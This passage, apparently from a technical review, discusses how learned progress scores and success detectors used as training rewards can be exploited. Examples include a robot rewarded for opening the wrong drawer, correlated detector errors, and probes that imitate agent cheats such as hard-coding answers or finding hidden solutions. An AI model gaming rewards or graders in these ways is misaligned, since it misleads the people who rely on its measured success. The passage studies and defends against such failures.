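Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B and found that it tended to label attempts as successes when the images were ambiguous. In one attempt to pick up grapes, the grapes seemed to be between the gripper's fingers from one camera, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. The model received all three views and labeled the attempt a success. Cropping the images to the part that showed whether the task had succeeded raised Gemini's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, but its accuracy on assembly remained below 0.60.

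### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real counterpart to the staged failure, in which a simulated robot was asked to open the middle of three drawers with the upper one already partly open. In one set of rollouts, RoboMeter's success test accepted 73% of the successful attempts and 89% of those in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead.

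They then trained the robot with different rewards. One combined RoboMeter's progress score with its success test, as Liang and colleagues recommend. This reward penalizes each step, so when a false positive ends the attempt early, the robot avoids further penalties.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% |
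| RoboMeter's success score | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboMeter's progress score and success test | 22.9% | 25.2% |

Success rose under every reward, but wrong-drawer failures also rose by about 11 points under both RoboMeter rewards. A designer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the second increase. On a real robot, policies trained in simulation on RoboMeter's success score opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's measure.

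The usual test of a reward model doesn't reveal this either. RoboMeter scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. Most failures in the test were easy to recognise because the robot had achieved little.

Luo and colleagues propose a check that needs only rollouts from the untrained policy. Someone sorts the failures by kind, and the designer compares the average score of each kind with that of the rollouts it could replace. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all rollouts, so training should make them more common. The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues used it, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

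In simulation, they could also correct the reward. After each attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the images again and had RoboMeter score the new images. Success then reached 31.3%, with 16.0% wrong-drawer failures, about the same as with the simulator's own measure.

### Why the detector needs its own source of information

The safeguards in earlier sections all depend on the detector returning 0 in states that the progress model overrates. If the progress model overrates 10% of failures and the detector accepts 10%, both are wrong on 1% of failures when their errors are independent, but on 10% when they err on the same scenes. For example, RoboMeter supplied both the progress score and the success test, and neither reliably identified the drawer that the instruction meant.

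Two different models can still have correlated errors. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 detectors. Two answered "failure" almost every time, and the other 11 were all wrong on the same 59 attempts. Given the accuracies of those 11, there would probably not have been even one such attempt if their errors had been independent. A majority vote of the best three detectors was only slightly more accurate than the best one alone, at 0.78 against 0.76. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result in which nine leading language-model judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

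A weight sensor under the shelf would provide evidence about the cup that the cameras can't, though the arm could still produce the expected reading by pressing the cup down without letting go.

For computer tasks, Hu and colleagues build some of this independence into Tev. The program that computes the potential Φ shares no code with the one that decides success, so a bug in one doesn't automatically appear in the other. Two more programs, also written separately, solve each task, and Hu and colleagues reject the task if the solutions differ. Comparing the solutions can expose an ambiguous task description, which separate grading code would not.

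Before any agent attempts a task, Hu and colleagues also run 14 probes on it that imitate known ways to cheat, such as submitting empty files, copying the input, hard-coding the answer to one version of the task, and looking for the hidden solution. They discard the task unless every probe scores 0 on both progress and success. Other tests damage a correct solution to check that the reward falls, and rewrite one without changing its meaning to check that the grade stays the same.

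Both graders still compare the agent's files with the same hidden solution, so an error in that solution would affect both. Coding agents also wrote the programs that generate the tasks, and similar agents can write the same misunderstanding into separate programs. The probes cover only tricks that someone has already thought of. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a detector's false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, since a trick the agent discovers during training will appear only in the later sample.

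## Does using progress only for exploration, or as a side objective, keep its errors out?

Most of the safeguards so far add the progress score to the policy's reward and limit its influence. A designer can instead train the main policy on verified success and use the score elsewhere. The score can guide a second policy, serve as a separate prediction task, or decide which demonstrations to copy. Errors in the score then don't change what the main policy is rewarded for, but they can still change what it experiences or what its network learns. A related approach keeps the score in the reward but requires the policy to meet a measured standard of success. All of these designs except the last either make the success detector more important or do without one.

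### A second policy that gathers experience

In *Learning by Playing*, Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot arm to stack one block on another, with a reward only for a completed stack. Their method, Scheduled Auxiliary Control, has one policy for this main task and a separate policy for each of several side rewards. The side rewards came from simple events, such as touching or moving a block, not from a learned progress model. Twice in each rollout, a scheduler picks which policy controls the arm. Every policy learns from all the recorded experience, using its own reward.

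The scheduler rates each choice by the main-task reward it led to in the last 50 rollouts. Until the first success, every choice is rated zero, so the scheduler picks them all equally often. *What, not how* (2020), which applies the method to an insertion task, justifies keeping the rewards apart on the grounds that a success-only reward doesn't steer the agent towards a worse way of doing the task.

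A standard algorithm trained on the stacking reward alone never learned to stack, while Scheduled Auxiliary Control learned it in all five runs. When the task was to put two blocks into a box with a lid, only the version with a learned scheduler succeeded; the version that chose policies at random got one block in. On a real arm, the method learned to lift a block in about ten hours, then succeeded in every one of about 50 trials.

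Under this design, a wrong side reward can't change which main policy is best, because the main policy's value estimates count only verified success. Holding the cup above the shelf has no value unless it leads to a success. The design also has no λ that a division could cancel.

The flaw in the cup model could even help exploration. Suppose a progress policy lifts the cup into position and holds it there until the main policy, which isn't rewarded for holding it, takes over halfway through the rollout. If the main policy opens the gripper one time in five, and 5% of those attempts succeed, about one rollout in 100 ends in success. An arm that started with random movements would hardly ever get the cup into position.

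Biased experience is still a problem when the score leads away from the goal. In the earlier example of the half-open door, the progress policy never draws back, so its rollouts never include the route that works. If it controls half of the rollouts, the main policy can find the detour only in the other half and needs about twice as many rollouts in total. This delay is much smaller than the tenfold delay when the same score discouraged the detour directly. But if the progress policy gathered all the experience, the main policy's training data might never include the detour.

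Side rewards can also influence the main policy when the policies share parts of a network. In one test, Riedmiller and colleagues had the arm always follow its main policy and trained the other policies only on the side. The arm still learned to stack, but later and less reliably. They suspect that the shared layers made it more likely to touch and lift blocks. That helped here, but a wrong side reward could make unhelpful actions more likely in the same way.

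### Matching a policy trained on success alone

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, keep the extra reward in the main policy's objective but require the policy to earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task reward alone. If this constraint held exactly, a wrong extra reward would not reduce task success, because it could only affect the choice between policies that are equally good at the task.

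The best possible task reward is unknown, so their method, EIPO, trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as the reference. The main policy's reward at each step is

(1 + α) · task reward + extra reward

The multiplier α rises when the main policy earns less task reward than the reference, and falls when it earns more. If the extra reward is λP, dividing the objective by 1 + α gives a weighted sum with a shaping coefficient of λ/(1 + α). EIPO therefore reduces the shaping coefficient when the main policy earns less task reward than the reference.

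In the cup example, letting go succeeds 5% of the time at first, and holding the cup returns 0.225. Letting go returns 0.05 × (1 + α + 0.25), so it becomes the better choice once α exceeds 3.25. If the reference policy has learned to let go and the main policy only holds the cup, the gap in their success rates raises α towards that value. But if neither policy has ever succeeded, there is no gap, so the constraint does not raise α.

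Chen, Hong and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with the game score as the task reward and a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states as the extra reward. EIPO had a 65% probability of doing better than training on the score alone. Adding the bonus with a fixed weight had a 49% probability of doing better than the score alone, so it helped and hurt about equally often. EIPO also had a 59% probability of doing better than training with a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule. In some games α fell late in training, which gave the bonus more influence when a fixed schedule would have withdrawn it.

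One rival method also trained two policies, but its only constraint on the exploring policy was to keep its behaviour close to the score-only policy's. On games where the bonus was useful, this method's average score, normalised by the results of score-only training, was 1.54, compared with about 436 for EIPO. A few games in which score-only training gets almost nowhere probably dominate these averages, and EIPO's confidence interval runs from 109 to 875. Still, staying close to a policy that rarely scores seems to have prevented most of the useful exploration.

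An exploration bonus usually shrinks as states become familiar, while a progress model can keep overrating the same failure throughout training.

### Matching a policy trained on the heuristic

A success-only policy is a weak reference on tasks where success alone teaches almost nothing. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, therefore use a different one. Their method, HEPO, starts from a heuristic reward, a dense reward that a person has usually written by hand. It trains one policy, π_H, on the heuristic alone and requires the main policy π to do at least as well at the real task:

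maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

J is the average task return and H is the average heuristic return. As in EIPO, the main policy trains on a reward of (1 + α)*r* + *h*, where *r* is the task reward and *h* is the heuristic reward. The multiplier starts at 0, can't go below 0, and changes according to

α ← α − η[J(π) − J(π_H)]

where η is the step size. If the main policy falls behind π_H at the real task, α rises and the task reward gets more weight. If it moves ahead, α falls and the heuristic regains influence.

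HEPO collects half of its rollouts with each of its two policies and trains both policies on all of them, so a training step needs no more rollouts than ordinary PPO. It also makes two estimates of the gap J(π) − J(π_H), by judging each policy's actions with the other policy's value estimates. Because single estimates were unstable, HEPO averages the two and takes the median over the last eight updates.

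Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 29 simulated robot tasks, with five runs each, using the carefully engineered heuristics that came with the benchmarks. The task reward was 1 for reaching a goal in most tasks and a measure such as distance travelled in some others. HEPO had a 62% probability of doing better than training on the heuristic alone, and the confidence interval lay above 50%. Training on the task reward alone generally did worse than training with the heuristic. EIPO improved on task-only training but not on heuristic-only training, and the plain sum of the two rewards did slightly worse than the heuristic alone.

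To see what happens with poor heuristics, Lee and colleagues also had twelve graduate students with varying experience each write a heuristic for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. The students could train a policy, watch the result and revise the heuristic, but had little time. Half used HEPO and half used PPO. Lee and colleagues then trained each method on all twelve heuristics. In the table, a return of 1 matches PPO with the benchmark's own heuristic, and each figure is the average of the middle half of the runs.

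| Method | Normalised task return | Probability of beating heuristic-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic only | 0.44 | 50% |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 73% |
| HuRL | 0.00 | 33% |
| Policy-invariant shaping | 0.00 | 22% |

HEPO did clearly better than heuristic-only training on nine of the twelve heuristics. Two of the twelve had a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet, and several others gave terms the wrong weight.

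The comparison leaves out two important baselines, success-only training and the plain sum. Some of the gain from 0.44 to 0.94 may come from including the task reward, which heuristic-only training never uses. Other tests suggest that the constraint also contributes. On three of the benchmark tasks, the plain sum was sensitive to the heuristic's weight, while HEPO did well over a wide range of weights.

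Invariant shaping scored 0.00, even though in theory it leaves the best policy unchanged. Lee and colleagues used the heuristic reward itself as the potential. That reward includes penalties for the arm's actions, so it doesn't measure how close a state is to success. A potential designed to measure that might have done better.

### How far the two constraints protect success

HEPO requires the main policy only to match the heuristic policy's success rate. If the heuristic policy holds the cup above the shelf in every rollout, J(π_H) is 0 and every policy satisfies the constraint. The multiplier α then stays at 0, and the main policy trains on the plain sum. If the heuristic policy succeeds 30% of the time and success-only training would have reached 80%, the constraint permits a 50-percentage-point loss in success rate.

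Across the students' twelve heuristics, HEPO's average return correlated at 0.9 with that of heuristic-only training. HEPO made better use of a poor heuristic, but its results still depended heavily on the heuristic's quality.

EIPO's reference gives the more relevant guarantee because it directly addresses how much success is lost by adding the extra reward, compared with training on success alone. On hard tasks, however, that reference may succeed so rarely that a policy could match it and still usually fail. When Lee and colleagues gave HEPO the task-only reference on three robot tasks, it performed notably worse, sometimes worse than training on the heuristic alone. A designer could require the main policy to match whichever reference is currently better, but this would mean training a third policy.

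Both methods enforce their constraint only approximately, and HEPO has no proof that it converges to the best policy. Lee and colleagues also note that storing two policies may take too much memory for large language models. People wrote the heuristics for the main robot experiments, and a test on one Atari game used a learned bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. These tests don't show how well HEPO works with a learned progress model whose errors the policy may find during training.

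### Teaching the network through a separate loss

For language-model agents, several recent methods use an extra signal as a side objective, also called an auxiliary loss. Each update also trains the network to predict something, but the prediction earns no reward, so it doesn't enter the advantages. *ECHO* (2026) does this for agents that work in a computer terminal. During GRPO training, the model also learns to predict the terminal's replies, which are already recorded in each rollout. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) lists two more methods of this kind, PaW and DGS-WM.

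This removes the incentive that ruined agents rewarded for predicting their next observation, because staying where nothing changes no longer earns extra reward. The side objective's weight, β, also keeps its intended size, because GRPO doesn't divide it by the standard deviation. But the agent predicts and chooses actions with the same network parameters, so learning to predict can still change its behaviour.

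Wang tested this with the same prediction signal, at a β of 0.1, in the ALFWorld household tasks. The table gives the success rates of the 4-billion-parameter model in 140 test games. Each column is one random seed, and a dash means that seed has no result on this test.

| What the model practised predicting | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (success reward only) | 42.9% | 40.7% | 48.6% |
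| The true next observation | 68.6% | 57.9% | 52.1% |
| Observations shuffled between steps | 81.4% | 67.9% | – |
| Random strings in the usual format | 87.1% | – | – |
| Random words without the format | 67.9% | – | – |
| Nothing, with twice as many training passes | 48.6% | – | – |

Predicting the true observation did no harm in any of the three runs and raised average success by about 15 percentage points. On the same seeds, meaningless targets did better in every case except random words without the format, which came within a percentage point. Extra computation alone and random noise in the updates each made little difference. Wang concludes that practising on any new, well-formed text acts as a regulariser, which changes how the network learns regardless of what the text means. Some of the gains that other papers credit to learning about the environment may have the same cause, although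 Wang didn't repeat their experiments.

If shuffled targets do no harm, errors in the targets may not matter much, but accurate targets don't help the agent either.

The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, was less predictable. Of its three runs with true targets, one dropped to zero success by about step 20 and stayed there. Another reached 71.9% in a check during training, then fell to zero around step 85. The third also fell to zero early, but recovered and finished at 85.0%, compared with 45.0% for the success reward alone. In the first run, the model's answers shrank from 179 to 36 tokens per step and lost almost all their variety. This collapse happened without any reward for prediction, since little counteracts the side objective once every rollout fails.

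One run with shuffled targets did not collapse and reached 79.3%. Another run, with true targets at half the weight and the same seed as the run that collapsed first, did not collapse either. The risk of collapse may come from combining true targets with full weight. But the evidence is weak, because if every such run had a one-in-three chance of avoiding collapse whatever its targets and weight, both of these would avoid it 11% of the time. In WebShop, one run of the 4-billion-parameter model with true targets finished 3 points above the success-only run and another finished 14 points below it.

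Wang's targets were observations, not progress scores. If a robot's network had to predict the flawed cup score as a side objective, it would learn to predict 0.9 when the arm is above the shelf, but the robot would get no reward for moving it there. The wrong labels could still distort the features the network uses to choose actions. Wang's experiments don't establish a limit on how much this could reduce success, and the two collapsed runs show that a side objective can do harm even when its labels are correct.

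### Choosing which demonstrations to copy

A progress model can also be useful without reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy recorded human actions, and the recordings often vary in quality. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 hours of recordings of people folding T-shirts with a remotely controlled two-armed robot. Their progress model, SARM, identifies the current stage of the task and estimates how much of that stage is complete. They used it to decide how much each short stretch of a recording should count in training.

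For a stretch of 25 actions, a little under a second, the method calculates the change in the progress score:

change = Φ(after the stretch) − Φ(before the stretch)

A stretch gets a weight of 1 if the score rises by more than 0.01, a pace that would finish the whole task in about a minute and a half. Smaller rises get a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how they compare with the other stretches, and a stretch where the score falls gets 0. Training then minimises the weighted average of the copying errors.

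Each policy started from π₀ and had 12 trials per task.

| Training data | Fold a flat shirt | Flatten and fold a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings, equal weights | 1 of 12 (8%) | 0 of 12 |
| Only recordings under two minutes | 7 of 12 (58%) | 0 of 12 |
| All recordings, weighted by ReWiND | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| All recordings, weighted by SARM | 10 of 12 (83%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |

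The gain over equal weights is far too large to be chance, but on the flat shirt, a simple limit on duration achieved much of it. SARM's clearest advantage over that limit was on the crumpled shirt, where the robot has to judge whether the shirt is flat enough to fold.

Results with ReWiND, an earlier progress model, show that a less accurate score reduces the benefit of weighting. In a separate test on the robot's own attempts, SARM recognised all 12 failures and ReWiND recognised 7. ReWiND also gave a high score to an attempt in which the robot crumpled the shirt and then put it in the corner where folded shirts go. Weighting by ReWiND's scores was still better than equal weights, but on the flat shirt it was no better than the duration limit.

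The policy gets no reward from the score, and the recordings don't change as it learns, so it can't search for states that the progress model overrates, as a policy in reinforcement learning can. If the model overrated every shirt in the corner, the robot couldn't discover by trial and error that moving a shirt there raises the score. It would learn to move shirts there only if people had done something similar in the recordings.

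But the model can still remove a necessary action from the training data. Suppose the gripper hides the cup from the camera as it opens, and the score drops from 0.9 to 0.8 just as a person lets go. Every stretch that shows the release then gets a weight of 0. A policy trained on these recordings may learn to carry the cup to the shelf and never let go, even though every recording ends in success. Detours can be removed in the same way, because drawing back from a half-open door also lowers the score.

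Nothing limits this loss, even though the weights lie between 0 and 1, because a weight of 0 on one essential movement can be enough to prevent success. The success detector isn't used in training, so such an error would appear only when someone tests the finished policy. A designer could check for it beforehand by looking at which parts of successful recordings get a weight of 0, and could give every part of a verified success a small minimum weight.
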